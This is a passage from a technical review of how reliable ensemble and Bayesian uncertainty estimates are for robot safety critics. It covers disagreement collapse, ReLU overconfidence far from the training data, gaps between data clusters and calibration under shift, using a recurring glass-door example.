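Chenreddy and Delage try to make better use of the disagreement that remains. Taking the most cautious estimate for each action separately can produce a set of estimates that matches no single critic's. For example, one critic might estimate a risk of 0.1 for braking and 0.5 for turning, and another the reverse. If a policy chooses each action half the time, the separate worst cases give it a risk of 0.5, although the risk is 0.3 under either critic's estimates. Their method, ERSAC (epistemic robust soft actor-critic), therefore builds a set of plausible combinations of estimates, such as an ellipsoid around the critics' estimates, and uses the worst combination in that set. One version replaces the ensemble with an Epinet, a single network that takes a random input and returns a different set of estimates for each draw.

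They tested it on datasets from policies that differed in how much risk they took, so that the data were biased in known ways. In a simulated moon landing with 1,000 recorded steps, the ellipsoid and the Epinet both scored 97, compared with 69 for the separate minimum. With 100,000 steps, the ellipsoid and the Epinet scored 104 to 107, compared with 98 for the separate minimum. Better use of disagreement therefore helped more when data were scarce.

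ERSAC does not make the critics less alike, since all the estimates still train towards a common target. Chenreddy and Delage warn that the estimates can collapse to a single value without measures such as early stopping or adding a prior. The Epinet puts its random part on top of the main network's features, so feature collapse remains possible.

An ellipsoid that covered 90 per cent of the critics' estimates did better than one that covered all of them, probably because it ignored outliers. Ignoring outliers would be risky in a safety critic. In RACER's simulated rollover, for example, the only ensemble member that predicted the danger early was an outlier.

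None of these remedies corrects a wrong label. Jiménez and colleagues advise designers to treat an uncertainty estimate as a lower bound and to check for bias separately, using held-out data or expert knowledge. Held-out drives that include sharp turns would reveal the critics' errors on those turns. The error at the table edge would not show up in held-out drives, because the same switch near the floor recorded those collisions as safe, but someone who has watched the robot hit a table would know about it.

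## When ensemble disagreement disappears

Critics that share an error can still disagree, sometimes enough to flag the state. In a collapse, their disagreement shrinks even though they have learned nothing new about the state. The five critics at the glass door had a mean estimate of 0.24 and a standard deviation of 0.25. If they later return 0.22, 0.23, 0.24, 0.25 and 0.26, the mean is still 0.40 below the correct value of 0.64, but the standard deviation falls to 0.014, so a threshold of 0.1 no longer flags the door.

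Disagreement among ensemble members should shrink as relevant data accumulate, for example in front of plaster walls after many drives there. It is a collapse only when disagreement shrinks where the data don't yet justify agreement. Researchers have traced such collapses to long training on shared data and to the size of the networks.

### Value networks that become alike

In *Preventing Value Function Collapse in Ensemble Q-Learning by Maximizing Representation Diversity*, Sheikh and Bölöni (2020) studied game-playing agents with two to four value networks. The networks train towards a common target, the mean or minimum of their estimates, but each trains on its own random batches of the agent's stored experience. Sheikh and Bölöni suspected that the networks become so similar that the ensemble works like a single network.

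To test this, they compared the activations inside the networks with a measure called centred kernel alignment (CKA). Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the activations of one layer in each of two networks for the same inputs, with the average of every unit subtracted. In its linear form, the measure is

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert}$$

where the bars denote the root of the summed squares of a matrix's entries. It runs from 0 for unrelated activations to 1 for activations that match up to rotation and scale. For two critics with a single output each, it equals the squared correlation between their outputs. Two critics therefore score 1 even if one always returns half the risk of the other, so a high CKA does not prove that the spread is small.

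Sheikh and Bölöni measured the similarity of two networks every 500 episodes during one run of a simple catching game. They highlight episodes 500 and 2,000, when similarity was fairly low and the agent scored well, and episodes 1,000 and 3,000, when similarity was very high and the score was poor. The pattern is suggestive, but it comes from a single run and doesn't show whether high similarity caused the poor scores or the reverse.

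Their remedy rewards inequality between the networks. Four of its five versions borrow measures that economists use for incomes, and apply them to the size $\ell_i$ of each network's weights. With the Gini coefficient, for example, network $i$ minimises

$$\left(\hat Q_i(s,a)-y\right)^2-\lambda G,\qquad G=\frac{\sum_{i,j}|\ell_i-\ell_j|}{2M^2\bar\ell}$$

where $\bar\ell$ is the mean size. Two networks of equal size have $G=0$, and two with sizes 10 and 30 have $G=0.25$. With two networks, the similarity of the output layers was above 96 per cent in almost all the plain ensembles and around 90 per cent in the regularised ones. The best regularised agents at least doubled the score of the other methods in a helicopter game and beat the plain ensembles by at least 50 per cent in a third game, over five runs each.

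These scores do not test uncertainty, and the size of a network's weights is a poor guide to what it computes. The common ReLU unit passes positive signals on unchanged and sets negative ones to zero, so doubling the weights into it and halving the weights out of it changes the size of the weights but not the network's output. A safety critic could satisfy the regulariser by rescaling its weights in this way and still agree with the other critics in the ensemble at the glass door.

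A further experiment used identical initial weights for all the networks. In two of the three games, the plain ensembles did about as well as they had with separate random starts. Random starts are the main source of diversity in an ordinary ensemble, but they apparently contributed little to the scores in those two games.

### Averages of many networks

Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, describes a collapse that needs no fault in training. Suppose an engineer replaces each of ten critics with the average of $M$ critics, and measures the spread of the ten averages. Each average estimates the same quantity, namely the prediction that the training procedure gives on average over all random starts. As $M$ grows, all ten averages approach that value and their disagreement vanishes, whatever the input. If single critics have a standard deviation of $\sigma$ at some state,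 averages of $M$ independently trained critics have

$$\sigma_M=\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt M}$$

With $\sigma=0.25$ at the glass door and $M=25$, the spread of the group averages is 0.05, so a threshold of 0.1 does not flag the door. Averaging adds no information about glass, but 96 per cent of the total variance now lies within the groups, where an engineer who looks only at the group averages will not see it.

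Kirsch demonstrated this with networks fitted to four points of a sine curve. As each group grew from 1 to 64 networks, the uncertainty fell even between the points, where there were no data. Ensembles of random forests, which average decision trees, behaved the same way. The effect is therefore distinct from feature collapse, which is specific to neural networks.

He also trained 24 image classifiers and divided them into groups of various sizes, from 24 single networks to two groups of 12. He tested them on photographs of house numbers, which they had never trained on. Larger groups gave lower uncertainty on these photographs and a somewhat lower AUROC for detecting them. Part of that decline may come from having fewer groups to compare, since the total number of classifiers stayed at 24.

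### Wider networks, smaller values

Kirsch hypothesizes that a single wide network may already act as an ensemble, because its last layers add up the signals of many units. He calls this implicit ensembling. A safety critic built from several wide networks would then behave like an ensemble of ensembles, in which each member is already an average.

To test for the predicted collapse, he trained ensembles of ten networks on handwritten digits and varied the width of the hidden layers. Mutual information, the usual entropy-based measure of disagreement, served as the uncertainty. The table shows how well it separated pictures of clothing from digits, and how much higher it was on average for the clothing:

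| Width | AUROC | Average gap in uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| ×1 | 0.824 | 0.188 |
| ×2 | 0.835 | 0.194 |
| ×4 | 0.840 | 0.169 |
| ×8 | 0.842 | 0.144 |
| ×32 | 0.847 | 0.099 |
| ×64 | 0.848 | 0.104 |
| ×128 | 0.848 | 0.100 |

The ranking improved slightly while the gap shrank by almost half. The widest networks would score best on a benchmark that reports only AUROC. A robot, however, compares the uncertainty with a fixed number. If every value halves, a state that used to score 0.15 now scores 0.075 and falls below a threshold of 0.1, although its rank is unchanged. Engineers who widen a critic therefore have to set the threshold again, for instance at the 95th percentile of uncertainty on held-out familiar states.

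That repair works only if the ranking is preserved, and sometimes it isn't. In *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) varied the width of the networks and the number of training images, using ensembles of ten networks and Monte Carlo dropout. Epistemic uncertainty should rise with more weights, because more settings fit the data, and fall with more images. On handwritten digits it fell with more images, as expected, but it also fell with more weights. On colour photographs it was lowest in large networks trained on few images, where it should have been highest, and this is the hole the title refers to.

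In part of that region, the AUROC for detecting house numbers dropped below 0.5, so the ensembles were typically more uncertain about familiar photographs than about unfamiliar ones, and changing the threshold could not correct this reversed ranking. Checking accuracy would not have revealed the problem, since the larger networks were more accurate than the smaller ones on the same data. The ranking also reversed for small networks trained on many images, a result Fellaji and Pennerath could not explain.

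A robot with a large network and few recorded accidents is close to the first case. But the experiments may exaggerate the hole. Fellaji and Pennerath trained for a fixed number of passes through the data, so a smaller training set also meant fewer weight updates. Barely trained networks may agree only because they still give every class a similar probability.

Kirsch looked for the hidden ensemble by searching one wide network for ten subsets of its weights that still classified digits well but overlapped as little as possible. Their disagreement nearly matched that of ten separately trained networks of the same width. But the search favored subsets that differed, so it may have created some of this disagreement. The subsets were also worse than the intact network's label entropy at detecting images of clothing. Kirsch concludes that the result is consistent with implicit ensembling but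 does not prove it.

### Infinitely wide networks

Kirsch connects the collapse to the theory of the neural tangent kernel, which describes how networks train as their width goes to infinity. He reads the theory as implying that all random initialisations lead to the same predictor in this limit, so an ensemble has no spread. Ghasemipour and colleagues used the same theory to analyse critics with independent targets, but their formulas still give a spread at infinite width, so the two results cannot both hold for the same networks.

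The difference comes from the function that a network computes before training. For an infinitely wide network that trains to convergence on a squared error, the prediction of member $m$ at a new input $x$ is

$$f_m(x)=\underbrace{c(x)^\top y}_{\text{same for all members}}+\underbrace{f_m^{0}(x)-c(x)^\top f_m^{0}(X)}_{\text{left over from the start}}$$

Here $y$ contains the training targets, $f_m^0$ is the untrained function, and $f_m^0(X)$ contains its values at the training inputs. The coefficients $c(x)$ measure how strongly each training example influences the prediction at $x$. They come from the kernel, which at infinite width does not depend on the random initialization. As with randomized prior functions, training cancels the initial function at the training inputs, but only partly or not at all elsewhere.

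With one training example and a new input for which $c=0.9$, suppose the initial values at the two inputs each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is 0.9. The leftover then has a variance of $1+0.81-1.62=0.19$ and a standard deviation of 0.44. At an input unrelated to the example, where $c$ and the correlation are both 0, the standard deviation is 1. The networks therefore disagree more at the unrelated input, as a designer wants. But if every network starts from a function that is zero everywhere, the leftover is also zero everywhere, and Kirsch's conclusion holds.

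Whether ensemble disagreement disappears therefore depends on whether the random initial function remains in the limit. It does with the usual random weights, but designers can remove it by shrinking the initial outputs or subtracting them. Ghasemipour and colleagues explicitly keep the initial function. Kirsch leaves it out of his argument and calls the link between the theory and implicit ensembling speculative.

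Members of a finite-width ensemble also disagree because their kernels vary with the random initialization. *Disentangling the Predictive Variance of Deep Ensembles through the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2022) separates this variance from the variance due to the initial function. As width increases, the variance due to the initial function approaches a fixed level, while the variance due to the kernel fades. If the designer removes the initial function, only the kernel variance remains.

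This could explain why the gap in Kirsch's table stopped shrinking at about 0.10 once the networks were 32 times as wide. But the theory assumes squared error, and his networks were classifiers trained with dropout. The theory also offers limited reassurance, because the remaining spread is proportional to the size of the initial outputs, which the designer chooses.

### What added capacity would change

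If the spread shrinks as networks grow, it may measure something about the networks rather than the data. *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* supports this reading with an exact identity. For a yes-or-no outcome, averaging the members' predictions gives a squared error that is lower than the members' average squared error by exactly the squared spread. Suppose two critics predict crash probabilities of 0.1 and 0.5, and a crash follows. Their squared errors are 0.81 and 0.25, which average 0.53, while the mean prediction of 0.3 has a squared error of 0.49. The difference, 0.04, is the square of the 0.2 spread.

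The paper then compared the improvement from averaging with the improvement from a bigger network. An ensemble of four image classifiers and a single wider classifier had about the same overall error. Their per-image gains over a single small classifier had a correlation of 0.81 on familiar photographs and 0.76 on a newly collected test set, so extra width mostly helped on the same images as averaging. The paper concludes that the spread of the ensemble's predictions estimates what more capacity would change.

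*Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization* (Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss, 2025) proves a version of this claim for random-feature models. Such a model computes $D$ fixed random features of the input and trains only the weights of the final sum, starting from zero. When $D$ exceeds the number of training examples $N$, the model can fit every example exactly. Under mild conditions, the average of infinitely many such models equals one infinitely wide model, $h_\infty$. The variance between members is therefore the expected squared difference between a finite model and $h_\infty$.

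If the features are Gaussian, the variance has a simple form:

$$\sigma^2(x)=r^2(x)\,\frac{\lVert h_\infty\rVert^2}{D-N-1}$$

The factor $r^2(x)$ is the uncertainty of a Gaussian process. It depends only on where the training inputs lie and represents missing data, while the denominator represents the size of the model. With 100 examples, going from 201 to 10,101 features raises the denominator from 100 to 10,000 and cuts the standard deviation to a tenth without any new data. In this special case, the ranking of inputs by uncertainty stays the same as the standard deviation shrinks.

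The factor $\lVert h_\infty\rVert^2$, which measures the size and roughness of the fitted function, is another reason critics trained without failures do not disagree. If all the targets are 0, the fitted function is 0 and so is the spread. This holds for any features because training never changes weights that start at zero and already fit every target.

Without Gaussian features, the ensemble variance can even rank inputs incorrectly by uncertainty. Dern and colleagues show that the variance is then not simply a multiple of $r^2(x)$, and with ReLU features and six training points, its shape differed substantially from that of the Gaussian process's uncertainty. They advise caution about using ensembles in safety-critical settings.

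It is uncertain how much of this applies to a deep critic. A deep network learns its features, starts from a random function instead of zero, and, in temporal-difference training, fits targets that keep changing. Dern and colleagues acknowledge that random-feature models cannot fully explain neural networks. They did find that ensembles of ordinary networks predicted house prices about as well as single larger networks with the same number of weights, but this tests whether the predictions match, not whether the variance formula holds.

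The theory also requires more features than training examples. A critic with two hidden layers of 256 units, a common size in robot simulations, has about 100,000 weights. An agent may store a million steps, in which case the condition fails even if every weight counts as a feature. By the same count, the condition holds easily for a network of this size trained on the 8,000 steps of deliberate accidents in Recovery RL's simplest task. The warning is therefore most relevant where data on danger are scarce.

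### The cost of keeping critics different

One way to preserve disagreement is to let the members act differently and so gather different experience. Lin, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) found in *The Curse of Diversity in Ensemble-Based Exploration* that this can make the individual members perform worse. They trained ensembles of ten agents that took turns acting and learned from their pooled data. On most of 55 Atari games and three of four simulated robot tasks, an agent picked from the ensemble did worse than an agent trained alone on the same amount of data. Letting the ten agents vote, or averaging their actions, often made up for the loss, which is probably why earlier studies had missed it.

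Lin and colleagues suspected that each agent learned poorly because only a tenth of the data came from its own behaviour. To check, they trained pairs of agents on identical batches, with one agent choosing the actions in 90 per cent of episodes and the other in 10 per cent. The agent that acted less did much worse. Both learned from the same data, so data coverage could not explain the gap. An agent that rarely acts has few chances to try the actions it overrates.

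Using fewer agents, or sharing layers between them, improved the individual agents but reduced their diversity and the benefit of voting. A larger memory helped only in some tasks. The most promising remedy was training each agent to also predict the others' value functions, which improves its internal features.

This problem matters for designs in which each critic has its own policy. Some of the disagreement may come from members that have learned badly from each other's data, so a flag based on disagreement would mark poor training as well as missing knowledge. Safety critics that learn from a fixed dataset, or evaluate a single policy, do not face the problem in the same form.

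Another approach adds noise to training itself. Keswani, Jain and Bhattacharyya (2026), in *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic*, use Langevin dynamics, in which every update moves the weights down the slope of the loss and then shifts them at random. Leaving out a term that speeds up convergence, the update is

$$\phi\leftarrow\phi-\eta\nabla J(\phi)+\sqrt{2\eta\tau}\,\xi$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\tau$ sets the strength of the noise and $\xi$ is a fresh Gaussian sample. Each critic receives its own noise, which counteracts the pull of their common target. In an idealised version, the weights eventually wander over the whole Bayesian posterior instead of settling at one point.

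Keswani and colleagues used very little noise in practice, setting $\tau$ to $10^{-8}$. At a learning rate of 0.0003, a common choice, a weight that the data do not constrain would drift by about 0.002 over a million updates, far less than the usual differences between initial weights. The method still had the lowest cost in 7 of 10 simulated safety tasks. Replacing the noisy updates with an ordinary optimiser lowered the final reward and made costs more variable. Keswani and colleagues did not test whether the critics disagreed more in unfamiliar states.

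All the noisy critics in this system predict reward. The system predicts danger with a single cost critic and an ordinary optimiser, because Langevin noise made the critic's estimates of the worst outcomes unstable. On a simulated two-legged walker, the agent with a noisy cost critic failed to stay consistently safe late in training. The final design therefore has no ensemble disagreement about cost that a robot could use as a warning.

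## Predictions far from the training data

For the most common type of network, the risk estimate becomes more extreme the farther an input is from the training data, and methods that measure uncertainty on that estimate can fail too. Premise 1, that uncertainty rises where data are missing, can therefore be false even for inputs far from the data, where missing data should be easiest to notice.

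### Straight lines beyond the data

Most critics are built from ReLU units, which pass on a positive signal and otherwise return zero. The points where units switch between the two divide the input space into a finite number of flat-sided regions. Within a region no unit switches, so each layer only multiplies and adds, and the whole network computes a linear function plus a constant, specific to that region.

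Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, followed such a network along a ray, meaning all the inputs $\alpha x$ for a growing factor $\alpha$. The regions are convex, so a ray that leaves one never returns to it. Since there are finitely many regions, the ray must end up in one that it never leaves. From there on, the logit of a yes-or-no critic is a straight line:

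$$f(\alpha x)=\alpha\,v^\top x+b$$

Here $v$ and $b$ are the weights and the constant of the last region. Unless $v^\top x$ is exactly 0, the logit goes to plus or minus infinity, so the sigmoid's output tends to 1 or 0. Hein and colleagues prove that, for any number of classes, the confidence in one class tends to 1 in almost every direction if no two classes have identical linear weights in any region. They found it hard to imagine a normally trained network that violates this condition.

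Far from its training data, a safety critic therefore returns either "certainly unsafe" or "certainly safe". The first answer may stop the robot needlessly, but the second can cause a crash. Suppose speed is one of the inputs, the recorded drives ranged from 1 to 2 metres per second, and the faster drives happened to be in emptier corridors. The critic's logit is −4 at 1 metre per second and −5 at 2. If no further unit switches on or off, the logit at 10 metres per second is −13, which gives a predicted collision risk of about 0.000002.

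Temperature scaling, a standard repair for overconfident classifiers, does not help here because it divides all logits by a constant, which leaves them linear. A radial basis function network avoids the problem by adding up bumps centred on the training inputs. Far from all of them, the logit is 0 and the risk is 0.5, which a filter with a threshold of 0.3 would block. *Provably Robust Detection of Out-of-distribution Data (almost) for free* (2021) also avoids it, by constructing a neural classifier that provably becomes less confident with distance.

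Hein and colleagues instead trained ordinary networks to have low confidence on noise images. This training also lowered the networks' confidence on other unfamiliar images, but a designer could not assume that it would do the same for glass doors.

### Five straight lines

Each ensemble member extrapolates along its own straight line. If the slopes of five members had independent random signs, all five would classify a distant state as safe only 1 time in 32. This illustration is optimistic because the members learn from the same record. If most of that record is safe, the slopes may well tend towards "safe". If each member has a 90 per cent chance of such a slope, all five will classify the state as safe 59 per cent of the time, even if they are otherwise independent.

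Moving farther from the training data does not resolve disagreement between ensemble members. Once all five members return 0 or 1, the standard deviation of their probabilities can only be 0, 0.40 or 0.49, depending on whether none, one or two members differ from the majority. *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing* (2024) proves more generally that, under its assumptions, the common uncertainty measures for ensembles and dropout in ReLU classifiers converge to fixed values far from the data.

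The spread of the logits, by contrast, can keep growing with distance from the training data. Suppose that the logits of five ensemble members have slopes of −0.8, −0.9, −1.0, −1.1 and −1.2 per unit of distance. Their standard deviation is 1.4 at a distance of 10 and 14 at a distance of 100, so any fixed threshold on this spread will eventually flag the state. The cautious estimate that Kahn and colleagues used for their quadrotor would not flag it, because it adds a multiple of the standard deviation to the mean, and both are proportional to distance. With a multiple of 2, the cautious logit is −7 at a distance of 10 and −72 at 100, so the estimated risk falls as the robot moves away from its data.

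### A Gaussian on the last layer

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, showed that a Bayesian head keeps the probability away from 0 and 1. The Gaussian weights give the logit a mean $m$ and a variance $s^2$ for each input. Averaging the sigmoid $L$ over this distribution gives approximately

$$\text{risk}\approx L\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1+\frac{\pi}{8}s^2}}\right)$$

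Far along a ray, the features grow in proportion to distance, and so do both the mean and the standard deviation of the logit. The fraction therefore settles at a constant. Kristiadi and colleagues prove that, whatever the direction, the confidence in the limit is at most

$$L\left(\frac{\lVert\bar w\rVert}{\sqrt{\frac{\pi}{8}\lambda_{\min}}}\right)$$

where $\bar w$ is the mean of the weights and $\lambda_{\min}$ is their smallest variance in any direction. This is below 1, but nothing forces it down to one half. If the mean logit falls by 1 per unit of distance and the standard deviation grows by 0.5, the risk settles at 0.04, and a filter with a threshold of 0.3 lets the robot continue. If the standard deviation grows by 2 per unit, the risk settles at 0.31 and the filter blocks the action.

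The designer can raise the standard deviation by choosing a larger prior variance, but this also makes the critic less certain about familiar states. In tests on pairs of image classes, using the Gaussian instead of an ordinary network lowered average confidence from 99–100 per cent to 51–68 per cent on noise whose pixel values were multiplied by 100. It also lowered average confidence on ordinary test images, from 94–100 per cent to 67–81 per cent.

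The averaging never moves a risk across 0.5, because it leaves the sign of the logit unchanged. Kristiadi and colleagues present this as an advantage, since accuracy stays the same. For a safety filter, the choice of threshold therefore matters, because a filter with a threshold of 0.5 makes the same decisions with or without the Gaussian. A separate threshold on $s$ does not have this limitation, since $s$ keeps growing with distance.

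The proof covers only yes-or-no outputs, such as those of a collision classifier. For a network classifying handwritten digits into ten classes, average confidence on extreme noise stayed at 99.9 per cent despite the Gaussian over the last layer's weights.

Kristiadi and colleagues trace the remaining overconfidence to the finite number of ReLU features. Their follow-up paper, *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020), adds a Gaussian process to the logit of a trained network. This process is equivalent to infinitely many extra ReLU features that switch on at increasing distances from the data. It has zero mean. Its variance is negligible near the data but grows with the cube of the distance, so the fraction inside the sigmoid shrinks towards 0 and the risk approaches 0.5.

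The table shows the estimated risk for a mean logit that falls by 1 per unit of distance, with a standard deviation that grows by 0.5 and an added variance of a third of the distance cubed:

| Distance | Ordinary critic | Gaussian on the last layer | With the extension |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.00005 | 0.05 | 0.30 |
| 100 | below 0.00001 | 0.04 | 0.43 |
| 1,000 | below 0.00001 | 0.04 | 0.48 |

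### Distances that a robot meets

All these theorems concern mathematical distance, and a camera image cannot be very far from the training data by that measure because its pixels have a brightness between 0 and 1. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem does not directly apply to images for this reason.

A robot is more likely to meet extreme values in inputs such as speed, force or range, especially when a sensor fails. For example, a rangefinder might return 65,535 when it receives no echo, although the critic was trained only on distances up to 10 metres. Checking each input against its range in the training data catches this without an uncertainty estimate. Clipping the input to that range instead would prevent the extreme extrapolation but hide the fault, because the critic would receive a familiar value.

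Moderate extrapolation is more common. In simulations by Hoel and colleagues, a truck met cars up to 1.7 times as fast as those in training, and a threshold on ensemble disagreement prevented collisions.

Kristiadi and colleagues also tested their extension on ordinary unfamiliar images. Because the added variance is small near the data, they applied it to the network's hidden features as well as to its input. The table gives the false positive rate of each detector at a true positive rate of 95 per cent, averaged over five sets of unfamiliar images, so lower is better:

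| Method | Trained on digits | Trained on photographs, 10 classes | Trained on photographs, 100 classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 28% | 39% | 72% |
| Ensemble | 23% | 51% | 75% |
| Gaussian on the last layer | 25% | 30% | 70% |
| Extension, tuned on familiar images | 4% | 30% | 66% |
| Extension, tuned with noise images too | 4% | 24% | 63% |

The extension nearly solved the problem for digits but helped much less on photographs. A guarantee that applies infinitely far from the training data is little use when new images are close to the training images, as an image of a glass door is to one of an open corridor. The ensemble did worse than a single network on both sets of photographs.

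### Gaps between clusters of data

Robots also meet states that lie between recorded ones. For example, a robot may work at dusk when engineers recorded drives only at noon and midnight. Foong, Li and colleagues (2019) found in *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks* that mean-field variational inference, a popular Bayesian approximation, is overconfident in such gaps. The method gives each weight an independent Gaussian distribution.

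A network with one hidden layer shows why. If its first-layer weights are fixed and its output weights $w_i$ vary independently, the variance of its output is

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)]=\sum_i\mathrm{Var}[w_i]\,\max(0,a_i(x))^2+\mathrm{Var}[b]$$

where $a_i(x)$ is the signal into hidden unit $i$, and $b$ is a constant with its own distribution. Along a straight line of inputs, each term is flat on one side and curves upwards on the other. A sum of such terms can form a valley but never a hump, so the variance between two points cannot exceed the larger of the variances at the ends.

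In *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019) prove that the variance between two inputs cannot exceed the larger of the variances at those inputs for Monte Carlo dropout with one hidden layer, as long as dropout does not affect the inputs. For full mean-field inference, they prove a weaker limit that applies on certain lines, including those through the origin. At a point between two inputs that is closer to the origin than both, the variance is at most the sum of the variances at the two inputs. If dusk is such a point between noon and midnight, and the standard deviation is 0.05 at both, then the standard deviation at dusk is at most 0.05 with dropout and 0.07 with mean-field inference, so neither would exceed a threshold of 0.1.

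These methods don't capture correlations between weights. For predictions to fit the data at noon and midnight but vary at dusk, a change in one weight must be offset by changes in others. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow but accurate way to sample from the Bayesian posterior, keeps these correlations. On the same kind of network and data, it gave clearly higher uncertainty in the gap, so the low uncertainty from the other methods was caused by their approximation, not by the Bayesian model.

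Foong and colleagues prove that deeper networks do not have this mathematical limitation. With two hidden layers, both methods can represent any continuous pattern of means and variances to any desired accuracy. But training did not find the right pattern. Between two clusters of data, the standard deviation was often about a tenth of what it should have been, and adding layers did not help. Even when training started from a solution with high uncertainty between the clusters, that uncertainty disappeared as training continued.

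The consequences showed in a test on 11,934 measurements of a ship's propulsion system, each with 14 inputs. A model started with five random measurements and then 50 times requested the one it was most uncertain about. If its uncertainty marked the gaps in its knowledge, it should have learned faster than a model given random measurements. The table shows the final test error for networks with one hidden layer and for a Gaussian process, which served as the reference for exact inference. Always predicting the average gives an error of about 1:

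| Method | Most uncertain measurements | Random measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian process | 0.04 | 0.12 |
| Mean-field inference | 0.94 | 0.15 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.69 | 0.22 |

For both approximations, choosing points by uncertainty was far worse than choosing them at random. The mean-field model never selected points from the clusters nearest the centre of the data. Deeper networks did better, but the largest improvement over random choice was 10 per cent, for dropout with three hidden layers.

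Ordinary test sets do not reveal this weakness, because they cover the same range of inputs as the training data. In earlier work, Foong and colleagues sorted several datasets by one input at a time and held out the middle third for testing. Mean-field inference was among the best methods on the usual random test sets, but on two datasets with a gap it failed about as badly as a network with no weight uncertainty. A Laplace approximation that kept the correlations between weights avoided these failures. Engineers can run the same test on a critic by holding out the middle of the recorded range of speeds or light levels.

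### When accurate averaging makes predictions worse

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, report that replacing poor approximations with more accurate Bayesian inference can make predictions worse on data unlike the training set. Their classifier, which averaged over networks sampled by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, was over 5 percentage points more accurate than an ordinary network on clean photographs. On heavily pixelated versions, it got 44 per cent right, compared with 69 per cent for the ordinary network.

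Their explanation starts with images of handwritten digits, whose corner pixels are always black. The weights attached to those pixels never affect a prediction during training, so the data don't constrain them and Bayesian inference leaves them at their random prior values. When noise brightens the corners, these random weights disturb the rest of the network's computation. Ordinary training with weight decay shrinks the same weights to zero, so the corners have no effect on the network's predictions. Izmailov and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in every direction in which the training inputs never vary. As predicted, noise along the least variable directions of the digit images hurt the Bayesian average but not the ordinary network.

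An ensemble avoids the loss of accuracy because each member is an ordinary network that ignores the corners. For a safety critic, this is not always an advantage, because the record doesn't show which unused directions are safe to ignore. If the robot's own housing always darkens one corner of the image, a stray reflection there is harmless and the critic should ignore it. But if the unused direction responds to glass, ignoring it sends the robot into the door.

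Izmailov and colleagues address this with a prior that has low variance in the directions the training inputs do not use. It made the Bayesian networks much more accurate on corrupted images, and often competitive with ensembles. But it works by making the network more certain that unused directions do not matter, so it would probably also weaken a critic's response to glass.

A Bayesian head for regression involves less of a compromise. If the model is linear in its uncertain weights, its average prediction equals the prediction made with the mean weights. Uncertainty about the weights of features unused in training therefore raises the variance without changing the risk estimate. The variance rises when an unfamiliar input activates those features, unless feature collapse has mapped that input to the same features as the training data.

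### Calibration as the shift grows

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known test of uncertainty under gradually increasing shift. It compared methods on images, text and advertising data. For the images, it applied 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur and noise, at five strengths each. With every method, both accuracy and the quality of the uncertainty estimates got worse as the shift increased. Good calibration on familiar data did not usually carry over to shifted data.

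The advertising task is the closest to a safety critic, since the network predicts the probability of a yes-or-no event, a click. Ovadia and colleagues simulated shift by replacing a growing share of the categories in the data with random ones. The table gives the expected calibration error over all the shifted versions of two datasets. A quarter of the versions had an error above the upper quartile:

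| Method | Photographs, median | Photographs, upper quartile | Clicks, median | Clicks, upper quartile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.127 | 0.288 | 0.097 | 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.049 | 0.180 | 0.113 | 0.149 |
| Dropout | 0.034 | 0.174 | 0.085 | 0.116 |
| Dropout on the last layer only | 0.136 | 0.292 | 0.100 | 0.136 |
| Ensemble of ten | 0.037 | 0.110 | 0.100 | 0.141 |

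On photographs, the ensemble was clearly the best calibrated under strong shift, and five members gave most of the benefit. A single network with twice as many filters did not match the ensemble, which is some evidence that the ensemble's advantage does not come only from its size. On click data, the ensemble was no better calibrated than an ordinary network, though it ranked cases better at most levels of shift. Restricting dropout to the last layer removed nearly all of its advantage on photographs, though it would save a robot much computation.

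Even the best method could be badly overconfident. In another test, classifiers trained on DNA from ten classes of bacteria also received DNA from 60 other classes. Fewer than 65 per cent of the predictions that the best method made with at least 90 per cent confidence were correct.

No method performs best across all the newer benchmarks. Raina and Schmah varied the amount of training data, which matters for critics because recorded accidents are scarce. They tested how well networks trained on handwritten digits could detect pictures of clothing. A Bayesian network's mutual information did better than an ordinary network's label entropy, and cutting the training set from 5,000 digits to 500 roughly doubled the gap, to an AUROC of 0.82 against 0.52.

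The experiments on photographs started from networks pretrained on a large image collection, which many robot designers would also use. Unlike mutual information, the total entropy of the Bayesian prediction beat the ordinary network's entropy on all four sets of unfamiliar images, but it raised the AUROC by at most about 0.01.

The 2026 comparison by Tangsali and colleagues included dropout, an ensemble and a Gaussian process on the network's learned features. When the Gaussian process model was trained on fastback cars and then applied to other body styles, its uncertainty was concentrated around the rear of the car, where the shape had changed, and was highest for estate cars. Premise 1 requires this response, though feature collapse would prevent it.

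The comparison also covered aircraft wing sections at steeper angles and simulated car crashes. The best method depended on the dataset and on whether the test measured calibration, the ranking of errors or the response to unfamiliar inputs.

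## Acting on the uncertainty signal

Suppose that the robot's uncertainty does rise at the glass door and the robot flags it. Premise 4 of the argument for uncertainty flags holds that the robot can then act safely. Designers can choose among several responses, and each relies on its own assumption:

| Response | At the glass door | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Raise the estimated risk | The filter compares a higher number with the threshold of 0.3 | Another action is safer and gets a lower estimate |
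| Slow down | The robot creeps forward | Moving slowly is safe, and a slow collision does little harm |
| Block the action | The robot stops or turns | Stopping, or one of the remaining actions, is safe |
| Hand over to a recovery policy | A second controller backs the robot away | The second controller works in a state the critic has not learned |
| Ask a person | The robot waits for an operator | The robot can wait safely, and the answer comes in time |

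### Pessimistic estimates

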